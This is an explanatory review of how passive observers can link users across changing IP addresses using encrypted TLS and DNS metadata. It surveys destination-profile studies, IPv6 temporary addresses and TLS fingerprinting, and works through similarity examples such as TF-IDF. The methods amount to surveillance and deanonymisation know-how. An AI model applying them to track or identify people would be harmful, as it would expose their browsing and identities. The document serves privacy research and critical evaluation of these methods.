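# Machine-learning correlation of users across encrypted TLS traffic: a surveillance and deanonymisation threat

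## What an observer can see in encrypted traffic

The Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol encrypts most web traffic between a client, such as a browser or phone app, and a server. It lets the client check that the server is genuine, keeps the data secret from everyone in between, and exposes tampering. It does not hide that two machines are communicating, when they do so, or roughly how much they send. Anyone who records traffic crossing a network can log addresses, connection settings and often website names without breaking any encryption.

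Researchers have studied how much such a log reveals about the people behind it, including whether it can show that two network addresses seen at different times belong to the same user. A device that changes its address every day initially looks like a new user each day. If a statistical or machine-learning model can link those days by the user's habits, changing the address protects the user much less than it seems to.

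The party recording the traffic is a passive observer. *Network-Based Website Fingerprinting* (Goldberg, 2020), a draft survey of related attacks, defines this as someone who can view packets in transit but cannot add, drop or alter them. Most familiar web tracking instead happens inside the browser. *SoK* (Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, 2025), a review of web-tracking research, describes trackers that take the form of cookies or scripts embedded in a page, and treats observing traffic from outside the browser as a separate capability. A passive observer puts nothing on the user's device, so deleting cookies doesn't affect the recording and the user has nothing to detect.

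### One visit, step by step

When someone at home opens www.example.org on a laptop, the browser needs the numerical address of the site's server, so the laptop sends a query to the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. The query goes to a resolver, a server that looks up addresses for many clients. In most homes the internet provider runs the resolver, though some people choose a public one such as Google's.

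*DNS Privacy Considerations* (Wicinski, 2021) identifies the name a client asks about and the address the query comes from as the two fields of a DNS query that matter most for privacy. An observer who sees both can infer that the client at that address is probably about to contact that site. Wicinski's example is a person's visit to the Alcoholics Anonymous website, which should be private even though the site is public.

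In 2021 almost all DNS traffic was still unencrypted, though encrypted forms were spreading in phones, browsers and large public resolvers. These hide the query from anyone along the path, but the resolver's operator still sees it. A single visit also produces more than one query, because pages load images, scripts and style sheets from other hosts, sometimes from dozens of domains, and browsers look up some names in advance for links that nobody has clicked. The queries may take a different route from the visit, so a party with no access to the web connection may still learn the domain name.

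Once it has an address, the browser opens a connection. Every packet carries the sender's and recipient's addresses in readable form because routers need them to deliver it. The server's address is enough to identify a site that has a machine to itself. But many sites share an address with other customers of a hosting company, and in that case the address alone doesn't show which site the user visited.

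The TLS handshake, in which client and server agree on keys, often reveals which host the client wants to reach. Its first message, the ClientHello, contains the TLS versions and ciphers the client supports, a random number, the client's half of the key exchange and usually the host name, in a field called SNI (Server Name Indication). Goldberg explains that servers use SNI to pick the right certificate or to pass the connection to the right machine behind a shared address. By default, SNI crosses the network as plain text. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, calls it perhaps the most sensitive item that TLS 1.3 leaves unencrypted, and defines an extension, standardised in March 2026, that encrypts it.

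The other settings in the ClientHello depend more on the software than on the destination. A browser version offers much the same ciphers and extensions to every server, so a summary of those settings, known as a TLS fingerprint, points to a program or library. Many people may run the same program, so matching fingerprints from two addresses are weak evidence of a shared user. Different fingerprints don't rule out a shared user either, since one person may use several browsers and apps.

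The server answers with a ServerHello, which an observer can also read. It contains the server's choice of version and cipher and its half of the key exchange. The TLS version determines what an observer can read after this message.

### What TLS 1.3 hides that TLS 1.2 left open

Under TLS 1.2 the server's certificate came next, in plain text. A certificate is a signed document by which a server proves its identity, and it names, among other things, the holder (the subject) and the authority that vouches for the holder (the issuer). An observer could often read the destination from the certificate even if the client had sent no server name. Older studies used this information. Cui, Gou and colleagues (2022) included issuer and subject among the inputs to *SIAMHAN*, their learned model for linking addresses, and found both fields in about 78% of the connections they examined, which dated from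 2018.

TLS 1.3 encrypts every handshake message after the ServerHello. This covers the server's certificate, the client's certificate if there is one, and a number of settings that older versions sent unencrypted in the ServerHello (Rescorla, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, July 2026 edition of the standard).

Encrypting the certificate in TLS 1.3 adds little privacy while the server name stays readable, because the certificate mostly repeats what the client disclosed in that name a fraction of a second earlier. The step was still necessary, since hiding the server name would achieve little if the certificate then revealed it. The change matters more for judging research, because a model that relied on certificate fields in 2018 could not use them on TLS 1.3 traffic.

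An observer can link a client's connections without statistics if the client reuses a ticket. The server can give the client a ticket after a first visit, and the client presents it on the next visit to shorten the handshake. The server sends the ticket encrypted, but the client presents it unencrypted in the ClientHello. An observer therefore can't use a ticket to link connections if the client presents it only once. If the client presents it twice, anyone who recorded both connections can tell that they came from the same client, whatever addresses it used. Rescorla advises clients not to reuse tickets and servers to issue enough new ones with every connection, since a browser may open six connections to one server.

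After the handshake, an observer cannot read the content but can still see each packet's size, direction and time of arrival. The TLS standard lets applications hide a message's length with filler, called padding, but does not do this for them. Rescorla warns that robust defences of this kind will probably slow connections and increase traffic. Guessing the content is easiest when there are few possibilities, as with a video service that has a fixed catalogue. Goldberg surveys website fingerprinting, a family of attacks that use traffic patterns to infer which page someone is loading.

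Website fingerprinting uses traffic from a single visit, but linking people depends more on traffic collected over days or weeks. The servers and server names that one client address contacts over that time form a destination profile. Much of the research on linking assumes that a person's profile this week resembles their profile last week.

### Shared addresses and personal ones

A destination profile reveals less about an individual when more people share the address. IPv4, the older kind of internet address, allows about four billion addresses, which is too few for all the devices online. Many networks therefore use network address translation (NAT), in which a router gives each device a private address inside the home or office and substitutes one shared public address on all outgoing traffic. An outside observer sees a family of four with ten devices as a single address. Some providers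 also use carrier-grade NAT, which puts several customers behind one address. The profile of a shared address mixes several people's habits, so no single person's routine stands out clearly.

Sharing an address only partly hides individual users, because packets also carry a port number. The router uses this number to keep connections apart, and Wicinski notes that it can help to distinguish users who share an address.

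IPv6 addresses are four times as long as IPv4 addresses, and there are enough for every device to have its own. NAT is rare on IPv6 networks, so, according to Cui and colleagues, an IPv6 address usually corresponds to one user rather than a group. Strictly, the address belongs to a device. A tablet shared by a family may show a single address, while someone with a phone and a laptop has at least two. A "user" in this literature is therefore not necessarily one person. Cui and colleagues identified users by browser cookies, which come closer to identifying a browser on one device than a person.

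An IPv6 address has two parts. The front part, the prefix, identifies a network, for instance one home, and the back part, the interface identifier, picks out a device on it. Cooper, Gont and Thaler (2016), in *Security and Privacy Considerations for IPv6 Address Generation Mechanisms*, supplied the terms that later work uses for the back part:

- A constant identifier stays the same on every network, for example because the device derives it from a hardware number. Anyone who sees it at home, at work and in a hotel can follow the device between them.
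- A stable identifier stays the same on one network and may change when the device moves to another.
- A temporary identifier is random, and the device replaces it regularly even if it stays where it is.

A temporary address contains a temporary identifier and is meant to prevent tracking. *Temporary Address Extensions for Stateless Address Autoconfiguration in IPv6*, the February 2021 standard by Gont, Krishnan and colleagues, sets the default lifetimes. A device opens new connections from a temporary address for at most one day, and the address expires after two. To make changeovers irregular, the device shortens each address's day of use by a random amount, up to 40%. Replacements therefore come after roughly 14 to 24 hours, and an observer cannot match the end of one address to the start of the next by timing alone. A device that joins a different network discards its temporary addresses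 and generates new ones. The previous edition of the standard kept temporary addresses valid for a week and recommended that systems leave the feature off by default.

Gont and colleagues acknowledge that a new identifier achieves very little in a home with a single device, because the prefix stays the same and is enough to mark the device. The method works best where many devices share a prefix or where the prefix changes from time to time. They also note that the local router can still track all of a device's addresses, and that packet sizes and timing are unaffected. They designed the method to stop observers from correlating activity simply by looking for the same address twice. They believed it was ineffective against sophisticated traffic analysis, and pointed to onion routing, which passes traffic through a chain of relays, as a stronger option.

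### Who is in a position to watch

Cui and colleagues list relay routers, whole networks, internet exchange points and website servers as places where someone could collect the traffic. What an observer can get differs a good deal from one place to another.

An internet provider carries all the traffic its customers send over their home connections. It often runs their DNS resolver too, and it keeps their account records. The operator of a local network, such as a university, an employer or a café, observes fewer people but is closer to their devices. Its router can match temporary addresses to a device directly, without a machine-learning model.

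An observer at an exchange point, where networks hand traffic to one another, may see a very large number of people but only the part of each person's traffic that crosses that point. The same is true of an observer at a router in the middle of a long route. Destination profiles built from such places have gaps, which may differ from day to day as routes change.

Website operators see all of their own visitors but no one else's. Because they are one end of the connection, they also have the decrypted content, including any login. A hosting company whose servers receive the traffic for many sites can observe visits to all of them. The operator of a DNS resolver sees the domain names its users look up, even though the resolver carries none of the web traffic.

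### Linking, tracking and discovery

Anna and Ben live in a student residence where all the rooms share one IPv6 prefix, so an observer cannot tell residents apart by prefix. Over two days, an observer at the internet provider records five addresses, A to E. Anna's laptop used A on Monday and B on Tuesday, Ben's laptop used C on Monday and D on Tuesday, and a visitor's phone used E. The observer has only the addresses and the traffic for each.

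Address linking is the judgement on one pair: do A and B belong to the same user? Cui and colleagues write it as

R = f(⟨Cᵢ, Cⱼ⟩ | κₜ)

where Cᵢ and Cⱼ are two client addresses, κₜ is everything that the observer has recorded over a period t, and R is the verdict, 1 for the same user and 0 for different users. In their formulation, f measures a distance between the records of the two addresses and returns 1 if the distance falls below a chosen threshold.

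User tracking starts from a known person. If the observer has learned that address A was Anna's on Monday, they then have to pick out B, her other address, without also picking C, D or E. The observer might follow a few targets this way and ignore everyone else.

In user discovery, the observer does not know who the users are or how many there are, and has to sort all five addresses into groups. The correct grouping is {A, B}, {C, D} and {E}. Errors can do more damage here than in tracking because the model's decisions about separate pairs have to be consistent. A model that correctly links A to B but wrongly links B to C may treat Anna and Ben as one person.

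### From linked addresses to a name

Even a perfect solution to the discovery task contains no names. It might show that one user had addresses A and B, visited the websites of a certain newspaper, clinic and university library, and was active mostly at night. The experiments of Cui and colleagues only link addresses to invented user numbers, not to real individuals.

To identify the person behind a group, the observer needs another record that ties at least one address to an identity. The obvious one is an internet provider's subscriber list, which shows which customer held which prefix at a given time. However, it names whoever pays the bill, who in a household or student residence may not be the person using the connection. A login is more precise. Gont and colleagues observe that if someone signs in to a service from a temporary address, that address offers no privacy against whoever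 receives the login details. The service may have the account holder's name, and its logs hold the address and the time.

Linking addresses makes such a record much more useful to an observer. A login from address B alone identifies B's user for a day or so, but if B is linked to A and other addresses, the observer can attach the name to the whole group, including visits made weeks before the login from addresses that had never had a name attached. If the group wrongly includes C, Ben's reading is filed under Anna's name, and nothing in the file would show that the link was a model's guess.

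### How studies count errors

A model's true positive rate is the share of same-user pairs that it links, and its false positive rate is the share of different-user pairs that it links. Anna, Ben and the visitor have five addresses, which form two same-user pairs (A–B and C–D) and eight different-user pairs. A model that links A–B, misses C–D and wrongly links B–E has a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 12.5%.

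A looser threshold catches more true links but also more false ones. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing.

A low false positive rate can still produce many false links, because different-user pairs increase much faster than same-user pairs as the number of users grows. For example, 1,000 users with two addresses each produce 1,000 same-user pairs and 1,998,000 different-user pairs. A model with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% would report 990 true links and 19,980 false ones, so fewer than one in twenty reported links would be right. Accuracy is misleading here, because a model that labelled every pair "different users" would be correct for 99.95% of them. Goldberg describes the same problem in website fingerprinting, where the chance that a positive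 result is correct falls towards zero as the number of possible pages grows, even though the false positive rate stays steady.

A study's results also depend on whether its test users were in the training data. In a closed-world test they all were, so the model can succeed by memorising each person's favourite sites. In an open-world test the users are new, and the model must have learned general signs that two records belong to the same person. Most users on a real network would be new to an observer's model, so open-world results are more relevant. Cui and colleagues criticise earlier work for testing mainly in closed worlds, and they kept their own test users out of the training data. In website fingerprinting, the terms refer to web pages instead of users, so a closed-world test there assumes that people visit only pages the attacker has studied in advance.

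## Studies that recognise users by the sites they contact

The oldest evidence for address linking uses only the names of the sites people contact. Much of it comes from DNS logs, but it also applies to TLS traffic because most of the names in those logs reappear there as server names. *A Survey and Evaluation Framework for Secure DNS Resolution* (2025) notes that an internet provider can use the server name to infer which name was looked up in an earlier encrypted DNS query. DNS queries and server names don't match perfectly, because devices store recent DNS answers and don't repeat every lookup.

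### DNS queries in a student residence

Herrmann, Banse and Federrath (2013), in *Behavior-based Tracking*, investigated whether the operator of a DNS resolver could follow people whose IP addresses change every day. Many German households were in this position because Deutsche Telekom gave its home customers a new address every 24 hours. Earlier researchers had mostly worked with small groups. Yang, for example, tested up to 100 web users at a time and reached 62% accuracy when the model was trained on only one earlier session per person.

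The University of Regensburg logged the DNS queries from its student housing in May and June 2010. The log contained 431 million queries from 3,862 users for about five million host names. Residents could typically register only one device each, and its address never changed, so the researchers knew which records belonged to the same user. They simulated an address change every midnight, hid the users' true identities from the model, and checked its predictions against them.

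Each day, the model built a profile for every active address from the host names that address had looked up and how often. The next day, it assigned each new record to the profile that fitted best. Of several standard methods, naive Bayes was the most accurate. It estimates which profile is most likely to have produced the new list of names, and it was right 74.4% of the time. Many of its mistakes came from assigning several records to one profile, which can't be correct if each user has one address a day. Keeping only the closest match in those cases raised the accuracy to 85.4%.

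The 85.4% figure includes both returning users whom the model recognised and users who were offline on the second day, to whom it correctly assigned no record. Herrmann, Kirchler and colleagues, in *Behavior-Based Tracking of Internet Users with Semi-Supervised Learning*, put the offline cases at about 15 percentage points, which leaves about 70 points for actual links. The 2013 experiment left out the most active 5% and least active 5% of users each day, and including them lowered accuracy by two or three points.

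In the later paper, the researchers counted only actual links, as a share of the users active on the test day. A simple search for the most similar earlier record linked 77% of these users using records from the day before, and 87% using records from the previous six days. The longer history helped because a user who was offline the day before has no record from that day to match.

Some users were much easier to follow than others. In the 2013 experiment, the model linked every session correctly for 12.8% of users, and for 90% of users it linked at least 61.2% of their sessions. Habits lasted long enough that when Herrmann and colleagues put four weeks between the two days, accuracy by their original measure fell only from 85.4% to 75.6%.

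The combination of ordinary sites a user contacted was apparently distinctive enough to identify most users. The model still reached 80.6% accuracy with only the 1,000 most popular host names, and 54.4% without the 100,000 most popular ones. Accuracy fell only to 83.1% when the data showed whether a user had looked up a name that day, but not how often.

In *Tracked Without a Trace*, Kirchler, Herrmann and colleagues (2016) used the same log for the harder task of user discovery. Their algorithm sorted eight weeks of daily records into groups. It linked almost all the sessions of 73% of the highly active users, but only 19% of these users had every session in a single group.

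The residence was unusually well suited to such an experiment because the university prohibited students from sharing an address through a router, so almost every address corresponded to one person. Herrmann, Kirchler and colleagues acknowledge that an observer of DNS queries could not tell apart members of a household who share an IPv4 address.

### How to compare two lists of domains

*Users' Fingerprinting Techniques from TCP Traffic* (Vassio, Giordano and colleagues, 2017) uses network traffic rather than a resolver's log. It takes domain names from the server names in TLS connections, from unencrypted web requests, and from the DNS lookups that came before a connection. It compares three ways of measuring the similarity between two destination profiles.

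The simplest is the Jaccard index. For two sets of domains, A and B, it is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of domains in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0.

Suppose Anna produces a new record listing a search engine, a video site and a chess site. An observer has last week's profiles of Anna, Ben and Clara, and wants to know which of them produced the record.

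| Person | Domains last week | Jaccard index with the new record | Similarity with rare domains weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | search, news, chess | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Ben | search, video | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Clara | search, video, news | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.24 |

The Jaccard index picks Ben, because it counts the search engine, which everyone uses, as heavily as the chess site, which only Anna visited. A method called TF-IDF, borrowed from text search, corrects for this by giving each domain the weight

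w = log(N / n)

where N is the number of people and n is the number of them who visited the domain. The search engine gets log(3/3) = 0, the video and news sites get log(3/2) ≈ 0.41 each, and the chess site gets log(3/1) ≈ 1.10. To compare two profiles, one adds up the squared weights of the domains they share, then divides by the square root of the product of the two profiles' own totals. Anna's profile and the new record share the search engine and the chess site, and each has a total of 0.41² + 1.10², so their similarity is 1.10² / (0.41² + 1.10²) ≈ 0.88. The weighted comparison correctly picks Anna.

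This method can also identify the wrong person. If Ben had taken up chess this week, his visit to the chess site would be treated as equally strong evidence that he was Anna. A site that only one of three people visits may have thousands of visitors in a city, so a visit to it would do less to identify someone there.

The third measure is a maximum likelihood estimate. It assumes that people choose sites in proportion to the sites' popularity but are more likely to choose those they have visited before. It then finds the person whose earlier profile best explains the new record. A very long profile overlaps with almost any record by chance, so a match with a long profile counts for less.

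### Campus users and households

Vassio and colleagues collected four weeks of traffic in early 2017 from two networks. One was at their university, where about 2,500 faculty members had office computers with fixed addresses. The other was a European internet provider's network serving about 5,000 households. In each test, they built profiles of 1,205 users from one period and tried to match each record from the next period to the right user. Random guessing would succeed about once in 1,205 attempts.

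| Network and length of each period | Median number of domains per user | Jaccard index | Maximum likelihood | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus, one day | 325 | 63.2% | 67.6% | 71.2% |
| Campus, one week | 710 | 76.9% | 79.6% | 82.3% |
| Households, one day | 556 | 80.4% | 84.1% | 86.6% |
| Households, one week | 1,785 | 93.6% | 93.7% | 94.9% |

The paper's headline figure of up to 94% comes from households. The best result on the campus was 82.3%. Everyone in a household shared one address, so in that test the researchers recognised internet connections rather than individual people. A family's combined habits may well be easier to recognise than any one member's, but recognising them wouldn't show who was online.

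Vassio and colleagues attribute the higher household figures to the larger amount of data and to more varied habits. A further experiment supports the second explanation. They combined the traffic of each of the university's ten departments, then tried to match individuals to their departments using the following week's traffic. TF-IDF succeeded for 73.9% of people, compared with 10% by guessing. People in the same department evidently visit similar sites, which should make them harder to tell apart than 1,205 people chosen at random from a city.

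The tests were easier than real tracking in other ways. In the week-long campus test, everyone had chosen to visit at least 20 sites in both weeks. The right person was always among the candidates, so the method never had to detect a record from someone new. Vassio and colleagues expected accuracy to fall as the number of users grew and warned that their conclusions could be too optimistic for larger groups, where false matches also multiply.

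### Domains that nobody chose to visit

Many of the domains in a profile are not sites the user chose to visit. Some supply parts of a web page, and others serve background programs, such as those that synchronise files. Vassio and colleagues call the chosen sites core domains and the rest support domains. They separated the two with a classifier that relied mainly on whether a domain had a substantial home page. It was right for more than 96% of 1,000 domains they had labelled by hand.

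One chosen site identifies a person better than one background domain does. The three measures recognised 72% to 79% of campus users from 70 chosen sites per user, but only 68% to 73% from 500 background domains. However, the median user contacted 641 background domains in a week and only 69 chosen sites.

Over a whole week, TF-IDF recognised 80.7% of campus users from background domains alone and 70.8% from chosen sites alone. Over a single day, the figures were 70.3% and 50.1%. Adding the chosen sites to the background domains improved the result by less than two percentage points in both cases. Some background domains probably reflect the chosen sites indirectly, since a page tends to load material from the same servers at each visit. Others depend on which programs a computer runs, such as file-sharing and update programs. The methods therefore partly recognise a machine's software, which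 would stay the same even if its user read different websites the next week.

Herrmann and colleagues found a smaller effect in Regensburg. When they kept only ordinary IPv4 lookups, to exclude queries that didn't come from a web browser, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 79.5%. The test was rough because it also excluded IPv6 lookups, more than a third of the total, which the researchers attribute mainly to browsing.

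### Four favourite sites

In *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, Oliveira, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied browsing histories recorded on people's own devices. The data came from a commercial panel of 2,148 people in Germany who had agreed to have their browsing tracked in October 2018 for payment. It contained about nine million visits to 49,918 domains.

The researchers listed each person's four most visited domains, ignoring their order. For 95% of the panel, nobody else had the same list. When the researchers instead drew sites at random from a person's favourites, they needed 2.45 on average to single that person out. A tracker that saw visits to only the 100 most popular domains could still find a unique list of five domains for 82% of people.

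The number of possible combinations helps explain these results. There are almost four million ways to choose four sites out of 100, and the panel had only 2,148 members. Popular sites make many combinations much more likely than others, but there are still enough for every member to have a different one. In a larger population, more people would share a list. Oliveira and colleagues tested this within the panel by varying the number of users. Uniqueness fell slightly as the group grew, and adding a fifth domain made up for the loss. They could not test a group larger than the panel, so we don't know how long a list would be needed to distinguish people across a whole country.

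To be useful for tracking, a unique list must also stay the same over time. Oliveira and colleagues therefore distinguish between identifying someone, which requires a list that nobody else has, and re-identifying them, which requires the same list to appear again. To test re-identification, they split ten hours of each person's browsing into two halves and compared the favourite domains in each. Lists of five domains matched for 60% of people, lists of ten for 80% and lists of fifteen for 90%.

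The often-quoted 80% therefore depends on ten domains rather than four, and on two adjacent periods of a few hours. The researchers make no claim about stability over longer periods. The result is also somewhat puzzling, because they counted a success only if the two lists were identical, and longer lists should differ more often. In their 2023 preprint, Oliveira and colleagues described the test as using lists from one period to find people in the other, and gave the success rate as 90% in the abstract. Given these differences, the uniqueness result seems more secure. The researchers confirmed it on two further panels, one French and one German, each covering three months of 2020.

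Larger studies of browsing histories show that many more profiles can be unique than can be re-identified. Olejnik, Castelluccia and Janc (2012) studied 368,284 internet users. According to the survey *Web Tracking* (2015), the researchers could distinguish 42% of these users by checking which of 50 popular sites each had visited, and 70% by checking 500. Bird, Segall and Lopatka (2020), in *Why We Still Can’t Browse in Peace*, repeated the work at Mozilla with two weeks of data from about 52,000 Firefox users. Schneier (2020), in *Identifying People by Their Browsing Histories*, quotes their finding that 99% of 48,919 distinct profiles were unique, but that they could re-identify only about half of the people who had visited at least 50 domains.

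### Later tests on more people and longer periods

In *Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing*, Elsaghbini, Fahs and colleagues (2026) returned to the German panel and concluded that even very short sessions are highly identifiable. They defined a session as a burst of activity with no pause longer than two seconds, and trained several models to predict which of 2,140 people had produced each one.

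The study's design makes the result hard to apply to network traffic. The models' inputs included each person's demographic details and a comparison with the same person's previous session, which an observer would not have for an unknown address. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether habits last, because the researchers split only each person's first 50 sessions between training and testing. Those sessions probably came from a day or two, since panel members averaged more than 1,000 sessions each even when a session could include pauses of up to 30 seconds.

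Crichton, Cranor and Christin (2025), in *Rethinking Fingerprinting*, provide a much stronger replication. They obtained the Regensburg and Italian campus data and tested a neural network on 1,244 users from each. With 18 days of browsing per person for training and two for testing, the network reached 88.0% accuracy on the Regensburg data and 85.9% on the campus data. They compare the campus figure with the 86.6% reported by Vassio and colleagues, although that was the one-day result for households.

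The same network reached only 64.7% on a new dataset from Japan. A security company had collected the data between January 2019 and February 2021 through an Internet Explorer toolbar, with about 150,000 users on an average day. Crichton and colleagues found two reasons for the gap. The toolbar recorded only requests made through the browser, about 269 per user per day, whereas the Regensburg log averaged 1,474 and the campus data 3,470. The original test had also assigned days to training and testing at random, which in a two-year dataset could put many months between the days a model learned from and the day it had to recognise.

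The researchers then reduced the activity in the two older datasets to the Japanese level and tested every model only on days after its training period. The models now had F1 scores between 0.64 and 0.68 on the three datasets. The F1 score combines the share of a model's identifications that are correct with the share of sessions it finds, and a perfect model scores 1. The close scores suggest that the underlying habits are similar in all three countries. They also show that part of the high accuracy on the older data came from recording nearly everything a device did.

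The score fell to about 0.4 when the model had to distinguish between 50,000 people, and changed little as that number rose to 150,000. People who kept returning to niche sites were easier to identify than those who visited many different popular sites. Most users had at least one session in which they remained completely anonymous.

All these figures still come from a closed group, because Crichton and colleagues included only people with at least one session in both periods. They used the toolbar's own identifiers, which belonged to installations of one desktop browser, as the correct answers. There is less evidence about phones. The abstract of a 2025 Black Hat talk, *Exploiting DNS for Stealthy User Tracking*, describes an analysis of 1.5 billion DNS requests from 30,000 phones over 30 days. It claims accurate identification within hours but gives no error rates.

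The Japanese data are most valuable for measuring how quickly habits change. Crichton and colleagues selected 25,000 people who had used the toolbar regularly for the whole two years. They trained the model on successively older three-month periods while keeping the test sessions the same. The F1 score was 0.571 with the most recent period and 0.339 with data 540 days older. The older profiles were therefore much less useful, but they still distinguished many people in the group.

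## Measurements of what handshakes and addresses reveal on their own

The browsing studies needed hours or days of traffic to recognise someone. A single message or address can sometimes be enough if it contains a value that stays the same when the rest of the client's address changes. The settings in a ClientHello reveal less about who the client is, because they describe a program that millions of people may run, whereas a resumption ticket belongs to one client and a hardware-based address to one device.

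### What a TLS fingerprint summarises

A TLS fingerprint condenses the settings in a ClientHello into a short string that is easy to compare. *Accurate TLS Fingerprinting using Destination Context and Knowledge Bases* (Anderson and McGrew, 2020) traces the technique's popularity to 2009, when Ivan Ristić released an Apache web server module that matched clients' cipher lists to the browser names they reported. JA3, introduced by Salesforce researchers in 2017, became the common format. According to *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), JA3 hashes the TLS version, ciphers, extensions and elliptic-curve settings. A hash is a short code computed from a longer input, and almost any change to the input changes the code.

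The security company FoxIO released a successor, JA4, in September 2023. Bocharov and Martinetti's *Advancing Threat Intelligence* gives an example from Chrome on Linux. The fingerprint begins with "t13d1516h2", which means that the client uses TLS over TCP, supports version 1.3, includes a server name, offers 15 ciphers and 16 extensions, and prefers the web protocol HTTP/2. Two hashes follow, one of the ciphers and one of the extensions and signature algorithms. The fingerprint records whether a server name is present but not the name itself, so it doesn't depend on which site the user visits.

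The fingerprint doesn't depend on the user either, so two strangers with the same version of Chrome will normally have the same one. Different programs may also share a fingerprint, because most developers use an existing TLS library instead of writing their own. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) notes that a program written in Go will probably match other Go programs.

Bocharov and Martinetti report that their company, Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for websites, saw more than 15 million distinct JA4 fingerprints a day from billions of IP addresses. That is an average of more than a hundred addresses per fingerprint, and the fingerprints of popular browsers must cover far more. Fifteen million is still a surprisingly large number of software types. Some of the fingerprints probably come from programs that deliberately vary their settings, such as an internet scanner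 described by APNIC that keeps changing the one cipher it offers.

One program can also have several fingerprints. APNIC lists four for Chrome, depending on whether the browser is connecting for the first time or reconnecting, and whether it uses TCP or the newer transport protocol QUIC. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports that a single tool can have different JA4 fingerprints for different transport protocols or session states.

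A fingerprint reflects the client's software, not its place in the network, so it stays the same when the client's address changes. Because many people share each fingerprint, Cui and colleagues used fingerprints as only one of several inputs to SIAMHAN.

### Browsers that shuffle their settings

In early 2023, Google changed Chrome and related browsers to send TLS extensions in a new random order for each connection. According to Bocharov and Martinetti, one worry was that servers would come to rely on a fixed pattern and then fail when Chrome's developers changed it. JA3 keeps the extensions in the order they arrive, and sixteen extensions can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, so the same browser now had a different JA3 fingerprint for almost every connection.

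Burgetová, Ryšavý and Matoušek of Brno University of Technology recorded 77 Windows and Android applications for *Towards Identification of Network Applications in Encrypted Traffic* and kept 16,427 connections for analysis. The connections contained 8,202 different sequences of extensions, but only 59 different sets after the researchers sorted each sequence. JA4 also sorts the extensions before hashing them, and the data contained 111 JA4 fingerprints, compared with 8,208 JA3 fingerprints.

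Shuffling therefore made the older fingerprints nearly useless for recognising Chrome, but anyone who sorts the list first can still learn almost as much about the software. The thousands of new JA3 values did not make individual users easier to recognise, because the order changes randomly with each connection.

### How well fingerprints identify programs

Anderson and McGrew used data from a large company to study how many programs share a fingerprint. Software on more than 70,000 computers recorded which program had opened each connection, and the researchers matched these records to the network traffic. They collected over 13 billion TLS sessions between July 2019 and June 2020. In May 2020, a median of 24.5 programs shared each of the 100 most common fingerprints.

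The researchers also examined a public list of 70 JA3 fingerprints associated with malicious software. They could translate 68 into their own format, and 59 were more strongly associated with harmless programs, such as Internet Explorer. In ten days at one site, 12 of the fingerprints would each have caused at least a million false alarms.

Their solution was to consider the destination too. For each connection, their system looks up the programs known to use that fingerprint and estimates which of them is most likely to have contacted that server name, address and port, based on each program's past connections. The researchers built the system on data from May 2020 and tested it on almost 279 million sessions from the first ten days of June. The table gives F1 scores for individual programs and for families of related programs, such as the Microsoft Office applications.

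| Information used | Program family | Individual program |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint and destination | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Fingerprint only | 0.895 | 0.886 |
| Server name only | 0.856 | 0.822 |
| Server address only | 0.854 | 0.818 |

Fingerprints alone scored 0.895, even though dozens of programs can share each one, because a few programs produced most of the traffic. One security program, Cisco AMP, accounted for 38% of the test sessions, so a system that always guesses the most common program for a fingerprint will usually be right. It does much worse on other software. With the fingerprint alone, the system found only 40% of the Microsoft Office sessions, compared with 99% when it also used the destination.

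Without server names, the system still scored 0.981 for program families by using the fingerprint, server address and port. This matters for judging Encrypted Client Hello, which encrypts those names.

All the data came from one company, including the data from a second site, where the system scored 0.986 for families. Almost all the computers ran Windows or macOS, and none were phones. The system also needed regular updates, because older training data gave worse results. More importantly for address linking, the experiment identified programs rather than users, and the researchers removed client addresses from the database they built. The experiment does support the idea that Vassio and colleagues were partly recognising installed software when they used background domains.

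The Brno data covered fewer applications but included phone apps. On average, 3.36 applications shared each JA4 fingerprint, and only 42% of the applications had a JA4 fingerprint that no other application used. Burgetová and colleagues compared several ways of identifying the application behind a connection. They combined each client fingerprint with a similar fingerprint of the server's reply. Each method produced a single best guess and a list of all the applications that fitted.

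| Method | Best guess correct | Right application on the list | Average length of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| JA3, client and server | 32.3% | 46.0% | 3.85 |
| JA4, client and server | 54.0% | 97.1% | 6.71 |
| Machine-learning classifiers | 44.7% | 91.9% | 3.55 |
| Server name | 76.6% | 96.2% | 2.00 |

JA3 did badly mainly because 52% of the test connections had fingerprints missing from the training data. The classifiers used the settings in the handshake but not the server name, and their best guesses were less accurate than those based on JA4. Burgetová and colleagues attribute this to different applications often sending the same settings, which leaves a model no way to tell them apart.

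Server names gave the best single guesses, perhaps partly because the researchers had removed connections to advertising and tracking servers, which many applications share. The researchers note that a browser's server names change with every site it visits, so this method suits applications that always contact the same few servers.

### Matching clients to groups of domains

Anderson and McGrew could check their results because they knew which program had opened each connection. On most networks, nobody has such records. Nam and Wan (2024), in *Clid*, tried to learn something about clients without them. Their tool, Clid, sorts clients into groups with similar connection settings and domains into groups with similar names. It then looks for the domains most typical of each group of clients, by giving each pairing the score

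W = f / e

where f is the average number of connections that a client in the group made to those domains, and e is the average number of connections that each of those domains received from clients outside the group. A high score means that the group contacts the domains often and others seldom do. The idea is similar to TF-IDF.

In one example, some clients had contacted an obscure privacy-services domain once and Apple's domains three times. No other client in the sample had contacted the obscure domain, but others had made 315 connections to Apple's. Clid still scored the Apple domains higher, at 0.43 against 0.29, because the clients in question had contacted them repeatedly. A person could guess from this that the clients were Apple devices.

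Nam and Wan took their samples from about 345 million handshakes recorded in one day at a large university. In a sample of 10,000 connections, Clid matched more than 90% of the client groups to exactly one group of domains. A match means only that one score stood out from the rest, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy. In a smaller sample, 65% of the client groups still passed a much stricter threshold, but 87% of the clients in those groups had made only one connection. With a single connection there is only one possible match, so it passes automatically.

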